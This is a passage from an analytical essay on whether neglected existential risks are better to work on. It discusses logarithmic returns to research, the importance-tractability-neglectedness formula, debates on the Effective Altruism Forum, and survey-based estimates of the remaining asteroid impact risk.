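In a more gradual example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units. Researchers who know how hard each problem is can solve them from easiest to hardest, while researchers who don't know might split their work equally among all the unsolved problems. The table compares the two approaches.

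| Total work | Solved, easiest first | Work needed for the next | Solved, all at once | Work needed for the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

If returns were exactly logarithmic, the next solution would take five times as much work after 1,000 units of work as after 200, and that amount would double by 2,000. Solving the easiest problems first comes close to this pattern, but working on all of them at once doesn't, because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer problems as they solve the others. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it settles. With 200 problems instead of 100, the work needed for the next solution rises by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the predicted doubling.

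The example also shows why the rule is unreliable for young fields. Researchers who take the easiest problems first solve 14 of them with their first 20 units of work, and the fifteenth takes only about twice as much work as the first. Under the *k*/*x* rule, the value of a unit of work would have fallen twentyfold by then. The early problems all take so little work that the value of the next person's work hardly depends on how many people have already worked in the field.

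Cotton-Barratt looked for logarithmic returns in real data. If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its results should arrive at a steady rate. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a roughly constant pace while resources multiplied. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly level despite exponentially growing spending. Manufacturers' costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, which Cotton-Barratt derives from logarithmic returns by assuming that firms learn in proportion to what they produce. He adds that people's quality of life seems to rise with the logarithm of what they consume.

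These examples are suggestive, but they are a mixed collection. Drug approvals could have stayed level for other reasons, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, and household spending is very different from research. The most relevant study for a new field is one he cites by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. If the value of the work follows the same pattern, the 101st researcher in a young field adds only about three times as much as the 1,001st, rather than the ten times implied by a logarithmic relationship.

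### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have much more data on large, established areas of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers that the research spending could have hired. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth in crop yields per researcher fell by about 5% a year, and progress against cancer and heart disease slowed at a similar rate. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

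All these figures concern percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Matt Clancy's later review, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, uses American corn to illustrate the difference between percentage and absolute growth. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from around 100 bushels, that same gain fell from 1.5% to about 1% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research became less productive, even though the same effort was adding as many bushels as before.

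A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* makes the same objection about chips. A researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one did in the early 1970s. The comment argues that people who want to do good should care how many lives their research saves, not the percentage by which it raises that number.

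The value of work on an existential risk depends on how many percentage points of risk it removes. Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% does twice as much good as cutting it from 5% to 2.5%, although both halve it. So even if researchers could keep halving a risk with the same effort each time, each halving would be worth less than the one before.

For the economy as a whole, absolute gains per researcher seem to have fallen too. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two models of American productivity, one with growth of a constant percentage each year and one with growth of a constant amount. They fitted both to data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict the next 36 years. The constant-amount model predicted productivity well, while the constant-percentage model greatly overestimated it. The constant-amount model also did better for most of the 23 countries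 they examined.

On this account, the apparent slowdown in American growth comes from expecting the percentage rate to stay constant. But if research effort rose 23-fold while the yearly gain hardly changed, each researcher now contributes about a twenty-third as much to that gain. Logarithmic returns would also produce steady gains from exponentially growing effort. Jones and colleagues caution that formal research spending covers only part of the effort that goes into innovation, so the true fall in each researcher's contribution could be larger or smaller.

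Other economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen on average, but that the firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had declined. Patents are an uncertain guide to ideas, since a change in the law can lead firms to file more of them. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in that same year, although research can take many years to affect growth.

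Part of the decline in research productivity may also reflect who becomes a researcher. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They infer ability from earnings, and find that people who left research for other jobs earned less than those who stayed. Bloom and colleagues measured an eightfold fall in productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a halving of average ability would leave roughly a fourfold fall to explain. A newcomer as able as the earlier researchers should therefore expect to add more than the falling average suggests.

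The number of people working at the same time may also matter. Cotton-Barratt's *x* is the same for 1,000 people working for one year as for 100 people working for ten. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research done at the same time, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. A separate review found only weakly diminishing returns as knowledge accumulates. If both are right, a field that hires quickly gets less from each person than one that grows slowly. But Erdil and colleagues also found that measures of research effort often don't improve predictions of progress, so any exact rate is uncertain.

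The evidence that returns diminish in large fields is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula describing how they diminish. There is very little evidence about small fields, because these studies require fields with decades of data and many researchers.

### The first few people

When only six people work in a field, a seventh may well add more than the sixth did. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this view while studying the welfare of animals that hardly anyone works to protect, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. He had counted it as an advantage that nobody worked on them, then realised that somebody would have to do the hard work of starting. The first people have no earlier research to build on. If they found an organisation, all its employees will be beginners with nobody to train them, and they must persuade donors to care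 about a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to expand suicide hotlines can fund a charity that already runs one.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, similarly expects the first $10,000 spent on most causes to go on organising, deciding what to do, and projects that turn out to be poor choices. Todd has argued that the fifth employee of a small charity can easily add more than the fourth. Someone running a charity alone has to do the accounts, the marketing and the research, while a group can divide these tasks, and registering a charity takes about as long whatever its size.

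A company in this position would normally expand until the advantage ran out, because lower costs would let it undercut its rivals. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that charities may not be able to do this. Donors often can't tell that a research group would become more productive if it grew, and the group may have trouble convincing them. So a small field may stay too small for a long time, even when further growth would be very worthwhile.

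William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, described the result as an S-shaped curve in an 80,000 Hours interview that Šimčikas quotes. The total good done rises slowly while the first people work out what to do, then steeply as others put their ideas to use, and more slowly again once the best opportunities have gone. MacAskill's example was war between great powers. He thought it extremely important, but when people asked what they could do about it, he had little to suggest beyond policy on hypersonic missiles. He took their puzzlement as a sign that work on the subject was still at the bottom of the curve. He said AI would have looked just as baffling if nobody had invested in thinking about it.

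Voting is a sharper case because, if a law needs 51 votes out of 100, the first 50 achieve nothing on their own, the 51st passes it, and any more are superfluous. Cotton-Barratt's derivation also has a threshold, *D*, below which work achieves nothing. It gives diminishing returns only because nobody knows where the threshold is, so every unit of work has some chance of being the one that reaches it. But for campaigners who know they need 51 votes and have 20, the next vote may be worth more than the last.

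Suppose six people can each spend one year working on one of two risks that nobody has worked on before. Each risk needs four researcher-years of groundwork, after which every further year does 10 units of good. If three people choose each risk, they do no good that year. If all six choose the same one, they do 20 units. Anyone who considered only the effect of the first year of work would get zero for both risks and might join neither. One reader told Šimčikas that the right calculation depends on how much one is prepared to invest, because set-up costs may use up a small investment but not a larger one.

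The first few people should therefore estimate what a group could achieve over several years, and be more reluctant to spread out across every empty field than the *k*/*x* rule would suggest. They should also ask who is likely to follow. Three people who finish most of the groundwork have done something valuable if a fourth joins them next year, but very little if nobody ever does. Skills from a neighbouring field can make it easier to start. The same reader suggested that campaigners could apply their experience with other animals to baitfish. Šimčikas thought this might work for lobbying legislators but not for campaigns against companies, because the baitfish business has few well-known firms whose customers would object.

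The need for groundwork isn't always a good enough reason to avoid a new cause. Šimčikas calls it a minor argument, which the value of learning whether the cause is promising can outweigh. MacAskill wanted effective altruists to build on the groundwork they had already done on AI, but he also wanted some people to investigate other possible priorities. Such investigation may be the best use of a first year in a field where no one else is working. Aaronson argued for working on something other than the Singularity by asking how anyone could prepare for it if it was centuries away. For the few people already working on the subject, answering that question could have been the groundwork that made it worthwhile for others to join.

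## Is a neglected risk a better one to work on?

If returns are logarithmic and two fields are otherwise alike, the next person adds ten times as much in the field where a tenth as much work has been done. People who want to do good often take this as a reason to look for risks that few others work on. But the fields may differ in more than size. A field can be small because nobody has noticed it, or because everyone who looked closely decided it was hopeless.

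### The three-factor formula

The usual way to compare problems comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It treats the good done by one more unit of resources, such as a year of work or a dollar, as the product of three factors:

- **Importance** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
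- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

80,000 Hours calls the first two factors "scale" and "solvability". Multiplying all three factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra unit of resources, which is the marginal value.

Suppose 50 people work on a risk. Solving 1% of it would do 100 units of good, and each 1% increase in the work would solve 0.1% of it. One more person is a 2% increase, so that person does 100 × 0.1 × 2 = 20 units of good. If 500 people worked on the risk and the other two figures were the same, one more person would be a 0.2% increase and would do only 2 units of good.

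Neglectedness is one divided by total resources, written as a percentage. Tractability accounts for how quickly returns diminish, so assuming that two fields of different sizes are equally tractable means assuming logarithmic returns. In Cotton-Barratt's laptop example, returns are not logarithmic, because an extra laptop helps as much in a programme of 10,000 laptops as in one of 1,000. A 1% increase means 100 more laptops in the larger programme and 10 more in the smaller one. The larger programme is therefore ten times as tractable but a tenth as neglected, and the two differences cancel out.

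Here, the *merit* of working on a risk means its importance times its tractability. Under logarithmic returns, the formula also shows that *R*, the value of a unit of AI work compared with a unit of asteroid work, is the ratio of AI's merit to asteroids' merit, multiplied by the ratio of resources already spent on asteroids to those spent on AI. The astronomer needs *R* to be above 2.5 to justify switching to AI. With equal merit, that means AI must have received less than 40% of the resources spent on asteroids.

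Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced a qualitative score with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling is easier to imagine than a 1% increase, but it makes the next unit of resources look slightly less valuable than it is. One reader gave the example of villagers who have each received $2,000 in aid. Another $1,000 would bring each of them 3 units of benefit, and a further $1,000 only 2. Doubling the aid therefore brings 5 units for $2,000, so the estimate for a $1,000 gift is 2.5 units instead of 3. If returns are logarithmic, this method understates the value of the next unit of resources by about 31% in every field, which doesn't affect comparisons.

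A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the middle terms of the formula cancel out, so any quantity could take their place. Oesterheld likewise notes that if the factors are defined exactly, their product is just expected value, and they are no longer the rough guides that people use in practice. The best defence of the formula is that its three questions are easier to answer than the single question they replace. For example, someone who has no idea how much good another researcher would do can often find out how many researchers there are. But people may then rely too heavily on the factor they can count.

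80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. On its importance scale, identifying every risky asteroid gets 4 points, equivalent to cutting the risk of extinction by 0.00001%. Eliminating the risks of nuclear war and pandemics gets 16, which makes it a million times as important. A problem with ten full-time workers gets 10 points for neglectedness, and one with a hundred gets 8. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only if their totals differ by at least 4 points, or a factor of a hundred. Having a tenth as many workers adds only 2 points, so it isn't enough on its own.

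### What other people might know

The Effective Altruism Forum post that contrasted charities with growing companies also models how much neglect reveals about marginal value. In the model, the good done by all the work on a risk is

(*K* + *U*) × ln(*r*),

where *r* is the amount of resources other people have put in. *K* is the merit you can see, and *U* is any further merit that you can't see. *U* can be negative, and it averages zero among risks that look equally good to you. The next unit of work is worth the slope of this curve, (*K* + *U*)/*r*.

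Suppose two risks, A and B, both seem to have a merit of 100. A has 100 workers and B has 10. The value of joining either depends on how those workers chose which risk to work on.

| How the others chose | Merit of A | Merit of B | Next person on A adds | Next person on B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 on average | 100 on average | 1 | 10 |
| With full knowledge and your values | 182 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

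If the others chose at random, you can't learn anything about hidden merit from the numbers of workers, and B is ten times as good a choice. The same is true if they chose carefully but based on values unrelated to yours.

If the existing workers knew everything and shared your values, they would have moved to the better risk until nobody could do more good by switching. One more person would then do the same amount of good on either risk, so you couldn't use neglect to choose between them. Since A has ten times as many workers as B, it must also have ten times the merit. If the hidden merits still average zero, the true figures are about 182 for A and 18 for B.

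Neglect could even be a bad sign. As noted in the post, if informed people leave a field empty, the first person there would presumably add less than the next person elsewhere. The logarithm can't represent this case, because it makes the first unit of work infinitely valuable.

Comparing only risks that seem equally important and tractable doesn't avoid the problem, because A and B already seem equal to you, and the others know things about their merit that you can't see.

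Real people fall somewhere between the two rows. Suppose you see how the workers are spread and think they are equally likely to have chosen at random or to have known everything. The next person would then add about 5.9 units on B and 1.4 on A. B is still about four times as good, even if you seriously suspect that everyone else knows better, so the model weakens the case for neglected risks but doesn't eliminate it.

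In the comments, one reader defended the assumption that returns diminish, arguing partly that very cheap ways of doing good must run out. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but trillions of dollars' worth would save more people than exist. Nobody can reduce the probability of extinction below zero, either. These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns, but the model already assumes that returns diminish, and the reasons don't show that other people are badly informed. The reader's last reason was that choosing neglected causes had worked well so far, and that people who did so in practice looked at why each cause was neglected. This was more relevant, and the post's author thought it could be very important evidence and asked for details of the successes.

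Another comment defended giving to neglected causes on the grounds that a grant to an organisation with little funding may teach donors more than a grant elsewhere, even if it does no more good. A further comment warned that donors who test only new ideas, and then back whichever did best in its first study, will often back a fluke.

How well informed people are probably depends on what they are choosing between. A reader of another critical essay on the forum observed that people think much more carefully about which project to pursue within a cause than about which cause to join. An astronomer may spend months comparing two ways to search for asteroids, but probably didn't compare asteroids with superintelligence before choosing astronomy. Neglect should therefore be a better guide to choosing between fields than to choosing between projects within one. 80,000 Hours similarly considers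 society's ways of doing good far from efficient, so it counts neglect as a good sign, other things being equal.

### Why do people stay away?

The model also suggests a better test, which is to look for risks that people neglect for reasons unrelated to merit. If you can identify such a reason and estimate how many people it has kept away, that part of the neglect is as good a guide as it would be if other people had chosen their risks at random.

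Differences in values are the clearest example. Suppose other people are perfectly informed but care a fifth as much as you do about people who aren't yet born. They will stop joining a field that protects future people once the next worker there adds no more, by their values, than a worker elsewhere. By your values, that next worker still adds five times as much. 80,000 Hours gives the general rule that if you care about something *X* times as much as the average person, you can expect *X* times as much impact, by your own standards, from working on it. Preventing either an asteroid impact or a disaster caused by superintelligence could protect an enormous number of future people, so caring more about them is a reason to work on existential risks in general, but not to choose one of these two over the other.

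*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists several other reasons why a problem may be neglected. It may mainly concern rare disasters or the far future, or its costs may be spread thinly over many people. It may involve values that markets ignore, require skills that most researchers lack, or not seem respectable. Most of these reasons concern the rewards for doing the work rather than the good it does. A politician who spends money on preventing a disaster that probably won't happen for a thousand years gets little thanks, however worthwhile the spending is. A shortage of skills, however, makes the field a poor choice for most people and perhaps an excellent one for the few who have those skills.

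The last item in that list is Hanson's explanation, in *Aaronson on Singularity*, of why academics avoided the subject. If they avoided it because it seemed silly, their absence was not evidence that it was worthless. Hanson agreed with Aaronson that AI written by hand was very hard and far off. He was concerned with whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. He thought this was likely within about half a century and deserved more attention than global warming or China's military power.

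Hanson thought that people who planned for the future of poverty, population or government were leaving the possibility of such machines out of their plans, and he didn't want them to be taken by surprise. He wasn't asking for more people to build the machines.

Experts sometimes call an idea silly because of what they know about it, as when physicists dismiss perpetual motion machines. The physicists can explain why such a machine won't work. But someone who calls a subject silly because serious people don't discuss it is only reporting what other people do. If a thousand academics avoid a subject because they have seen one another avoid it, their avoidance is very little evidence about the subject itself.

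It therefore helps to know whether anyone has examined a risk and rejected it. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, publishes the names of those it considered but decided not to pursue. One commenter on the model found this useful because it shows donors when neglect is deliberate, and wished more funders did it.

Aaronson was unusual in publishing his reasons for staying away, and some of them concerned the subject itself. His experience of AI research was evidence that human-level AI would be hard to build. But it bore more on when such a machine would arrive than on what people could usefully do beforehand, and it had little bearing on brain emulation. Hanson's explanation probably fits Aaronson less well than it fits people who never looked at the subject.

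People can be right that a field is neglected for a bad reason and still be wrong about which part of it matters. Hanson was right that academics were overlooking something important, and Aaronson has since conceded this about AI. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems that have improved so quickly are those that companies train on large amounts of data.

Ageing is a harder case to judge. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health to it, yet only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its underlying causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. That difficulty is a reason not to work on it now, although the size of the problem might outweigh it. The number of institutes also understates the relevant work, since most progress on ageing probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts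 only direct work on a problem and accounts for other work by giving the problem a lower tractability score.

Knowing why people avoid a field can also show what kind of help it needs. A field that is small because its work is tedious needs people who don't mind tedium, but if it is small because it seems silly, a respected scientist who takes it seriously may add more than another enthusiast. Hanson told Aaronson that changing the perception of silliness could be "of great value". Aaronson's standing as a computer scientist gave him an advantage in doing this that few people already in the field could match, and he might have been able to use it without giving up much of his work on quantum computing.

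### Differences between people

The more serious objection from the critic who brought up dragons was that a few unusual people do most of the work of solving problems. If one person can do a hundred times as much as another in the right field, we can't learn much about what a particular newcomer would add by counting the people already there. The critic therefore wanted to compare pairings of a person with a cause, not just causes.

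Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that the framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference. Fit is scored from 0, for someone with no motivation or no relevant skills, to 4, for someone who could become a world leader in the field. Going from 0 to 4 is worth as much as moving to a field with a hundredth of the resources. 80,000 Hours adds that people easily underestimate how interested and knowledgeable they could become in a new subject.

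This answer seems adequate as long as people account for their fit. The astronomer's fit makes a difference of only a factor of 2.5, which a large gap in resources would outweigh. But someone with a rare talent for asteroid work could reasonably stay in that field even if it had fifty times as many people as the alternative.

Money and people are not interchangeable either. In April 2026, Donny Feng argued that a well-funded field may still be short of people with the right skills, and that AI safety may be an example. Another field may have little funding because nobody knows what to do with more, and sending people there won't help.

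The reply from 80,000 Hours had raised the possibility of measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. Extra money then makes each additional person more productive. If the good done is also logarithmic in effective resources, the formula becomes

ln(√*F* × √*T*) = ½ ln(*F*) + ½ ln(*T*),

where *F* is funding and *T* is the number of people. The value of one more person is the slope with respect to *T*, which is 1/(2*T*), so the amount of funding no longer matters. Under these assumptions, people choosing a career should count the workers in a field and donors should count the money. A field with a billion dollars and twenty researchers would be crowded for a donor and nearly empty for a researcher. The square roots are only a convenient guess, but a person choosing where to work should clearly not judge a field by its budget alone.

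### "But it isn't neglected"

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that researchers often give neglectedness too much weight because it is usually the easiest factor to estimate. Some dismiss a problem as soon as they learn that other groups are interested in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to ruling out a problem on neglectedness alone, since its priority depends on the product of all three factors. They also warn that the formula is meant for individuals, not whole research communities.

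Their ratings of AI safety problems show the difference. Anomaly detection, which means spotting when an AI system faces or does something unusual, gets three marks for importance and two each for neglectedness and tractability. Value clarification, which means building AI that can do research in moral philosophy, gets three for importance, three for neglectedness and one for tractability. Anyone who insisted on three marks for neglectedness would choose value clarification, but multiplying the marks, which is admittedly crude, gives anomaly detection 12 and value clarification 9.

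Climate change is the usual example of a cause that people dismiss too quickly. The critic on the forum faulted 80,000 Hours for counting the American government's $8 billion a year of direct spending as an argument against working on it. A reader agreed that this was odd, because there might be room for $10 billion before returns began to fall, but thought that in a crowded field someone else would be more likely to do the same work if you didn't. The critic answered that this depends on how much of the work others have covered, not how many people work in the field. A field that has a thousand people and needs three thousand may have more work left undone than one that has fifty and needs a hundred.

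The complaint became more widespread in 2025. In a March 2025 entry in *tlevin's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin (2023) wrote that the concept of neglectedness had been "a disaster" for effective altruism, while admitting that this was hyperbole. tlevin proposed dropping neglectedness and asking directly how important a cause is and how tractable it is now. People often spend money badly, so a crowded field can still contain excellent opportunities. For example, the world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund protein-design work that won a Nobel Prize.

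Part of this disagreement is about words. tlevin uses "tractability" to mean the share of a problem that one more unit of resources would solve, which in the formula is tractability multiplied by neglectedness. Estimating that share directly is better where possible, because the formula was only a way to calculate it.

Several people replied that the examples defined the fields too broadly. Michael Dickens said that calling scientific research crowded is like saying that shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters receive a lot of money. He couldn't think of a good project that wasn't neglected. Karthik Tadepalli added that every neglected field is part of a larger one that isn't, so the heuristic is useful for finding the neglected part. He also said that funding even an important and tractable project may change nothing if other funders are ready to pay for it. tlevin accepted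 that it matters whether someone else would do the work.

These replies are convincing, but they make neglectedness harder to measure. Whether a field looks crowded depends on where one draws its boundary, which a person can choose to suit the conclusion. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. It partly remedies this by using the same definition to judge a problem's importance and its neglectedness, so that nobody pairs the benefits of all medical research with the small number of people who study one disease.

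That spring, *kuhanj's quick takes* argued that people had lost a great deal of impact by using neglectedness as a shortcut to avoid investigating whole areas. The main example was American politics, but kuhanj declined to give details in public. One commenter replied that it was hard to give private evidence much weight, and that nobody has time to evaluate every cause. Another thought that the Trump administration's cuts to USAID, the American government's aid agency, had far outweighed everything effective altruists had done for global health. That suggests politics deserved a closer look, but it doesn't suggest that one more person could have prevented the cuts.

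Feng objected that people who look for neglected causes may leave a promising one just before it takes off, because returns sometimes increase. His example was solar power. Global investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, although solar still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thought money spent now would lower costs and speed up adoption, while donors looking for neglected causes would fund geothermal energy instead.

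Feng may be right about the returns to solar investment as a whole. But at that rate of spending, an extra million dollars adds about 0.00013% to the year's total, so solar would need a very large advantage in importance or tractability to be the better choice for a small donor. Feng claims only that neglectedness is not a universal measure of marginal impact, not that well-funded causes are generally better.

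People who work on AI still use the heuristic. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urged effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to neglected subjects such as the welfare and persuasive power of AI systems. Even if a risk has become less neglected overall, there may still be parts of it that hardly anyone works on.

People can be tempted to give neglected topics too much attention. David Althaus, replying to tlevin, said that these topics tend to be intellectually interesting and to attract people who enjoy disagreeing with the majority. He thought he had probably spent too much time on some of them himself, including the creation of universes in a laboratory.

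## How large is the asteroid risk, and what is left to do about it?

People choosing which risk to work on can judge how much of the problem is left to solve better for asteroids than for most risks, where they usually have to guess. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids come near the Earth and count how many they have found, so they can also estimate how much risk each stage of the work removed.

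### How often do large asteroids hit the Earth?

One way to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth is to count craters on the Moon, which has no weather to wear them away. A 1-kilometre asteroid leaves a lunar crater about 20 kilometres wide. Geologists who know the age of a surface and the sizes of its craters can work out how often asteroids of each size have struck it, then adjust for the Earth being a bigger target.

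The other way is to survey the sky. Astronomers count the asteroids their telescopes detect, correct for those they probably missed, and multiply the total by the average asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 830 near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's) are wider than 1 kilometre, and about 20,000 are wider than 140 metres. Each object wider than 1 kilometre has roughly two chances in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year, so one should hit about every 640,000 years. One wider than 140 metres should hit about every 20,000 years.

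The two methods give roughly the same impact rate for large objects. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares a survey-based rate for the Earth with a crater-based rate for the Moon. The Earth's rate is about 12 times as high, which is close to what we would expect because the Earth is about 13 times as large a target. If the Earth instead receives 20 times as many impacts as the Moon, as Nesvorný and colleagues assume, the craters imply a rate for the Earth about 1.7 times the survey-based rate.

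Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of 5 million objects for 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. That implies an impact by an object wider than 140 metres about every 11,000 years, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only three hits. The earlier estimates they collected, published since 1941, range from one impact every 2,000 years to one every 100,000. The estimates have shown no clear trend as astronomers have found more objects, which suggests that undiscovered objects follow much the same kinds of orbits as known ones.

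Researchers agree less about how often small asteroids hit Earth. Nesvorný and colleagues' model predicts an impact by a 10-metre object about every 40 years, but observations of fireballs suggest one every 10 years. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), which compares twelve observational records, describes the cause of the mismatch as unresolved. The mismatch doesn't affect the risk of extinction, but it matters for people near an impact. The 18-metre object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured more than 1,000 people.

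### Why finding an asteroid lowers the risk

Finding an asteroid changes our estimate of the risk it poses but not its orbit, which determines whether it will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Until someone finds it, we can only give it the average chance of a collision. Once astronomers have tracked it for long enough, they can almost always rule out a collision for the next century. In the same way, a cook with twenty unlabelled jars, one of which may contain poison, is in less danger after testing nineteen and finding them safe, even though the tests don't change what is in the jars.

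An asteroid search saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that is going to hit Earth, early enough to deflect it or evacuate the area. The search is much more likely to find nothing dangerous, in which case people learn that they can put their effort elsewhere. They still need to do some searching, because forecasts become unreliable beyond about a century and new asteroids drift in from the belt between Mars and Jupiter.

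### What the surveys have found

When Congress told NASA in 1998 to search for asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, astronomers knew of about 200, or roughly 20% of the total (Astronomy, 2025). By 14 August 2025 they had found 874 and expected to find about 50 more (NASA, *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025*, 2025). The 874 already exceed Nesvorný and colleagues' estimate of the total, probably because astronomers usually infer an asteroid's width from its brightness and so overestimate the width of some unusually shiny ones.

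In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found 24% by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% in February 2026. The percentages differ partly because nobody knows exactly how many of these objects exist. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues compare range from 38% to 55%.

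The table combines Nesvorný and colleagues' impact rates with NASA's counts from August 2025. It assumes that an undiscovered object is as likely to hit the Earth as any other of its size.

| Width | Chance of an impact per century, ignoring the catalogue | Share found | Chance of an impact per century by an undiscovered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 1 in 6,400 | 95% | 1 in 120,000 |
| Over 140 m | 1 in 200 | 45% | 1 in 360 |

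Large asteroids were cheap to find because they are bright and there are few of them. A 1-kilometre asteroid reflects about 50 times as much sunlight as a 140-metre one with the same surface, so modest telescopes on the ground can see it from much further away. According to the Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on surveys for the five years after 2005. The total, under $20 million, is an eightieth of what NASA expects to spend on its next search telescope.

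Those cheap surveys also dealt with the asteroids that could kill the most people. *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022), a study for the research group CEARCH, estimates that there is about a 1 in 5,000 chance of an asteroid wider than 1.5 kilometres hitting Earth in a given century, and that the impact would kill 3.4 billion people. Before any of these asteroids were catalogued, that meant an average of 680,000 deaths a century. If astronomers have found 95% of them and none of those is on course to hit, the average falls to 34,000, which is the most that finding the rest could prevent.

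Tan puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 50 and 300 metres wide at 0.5% a year, with 145,000 deaths per impact, or about 72,500 expected deaths a century. Surveys have missed most asteroids of this size, so these now account for most of the expected deaths from impacts. But any one of them would cause only regional damage. Nugent and colleagues note that a 140-metre object landing in the ocean might kill nobody, and cite a study that treats objects narrower than 300 metres as too small to have global effects.

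New discoveries are mostly small. Astronomers found 3,398 near-Earth objects in 2025, but the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes undiscovered large ones as increasingly rare.

### The remaining risk of extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that an asteroid or comet would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. As a rough check, the 2024 impact rates from Nesvorný and colleagues give about 30 impacts by objects wider than 5 kilometres every billion years, or one chance in 330,000 per century. If surveys have missed 5% of these objects, the chance that an undiscovered one will hit this century is about one in 6.7 million. The true figure is probably lower, since the largest asteroids are the easiest to find. Some people might also survive an impact. Tan estimates that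 an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres, about the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, would kill 6.3 billion people, leaving well over a billion alive.

That calculation leaves out long-period comets, because the model covers only orbits up to about four times the size of the Earth's. These comets spend most of their time in the outer solar system and may take thousands of years to return, so astronomers can't catalogue one in advance if it last came near the Sun before telescopes existed. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* notes that comets move faster than asteroids, are harder to spot and often arrive with very little warning. In February 2026 the catalogue held 40,792 near-Earth asteroids and only 124 comets, according to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026).

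If Ord's figure and the rough check are both right, most of the remaining existential risk must come from comets, or from smaller impacts with unexpectedly lasting effects. Another asteroid survey would do little to reduce either risk. A spacecraft that could deflect an object at short notice or a plan for feeding people while dust blocked the sunlight might help.

Mid-sized asteroids also still surprise astronomers. In July 2019 they discovered one between 60 and 130 metres wide on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. The next year they found another, between 50 and 200 metres wide, only after it had gone by.

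### Money, staff and the next telescope

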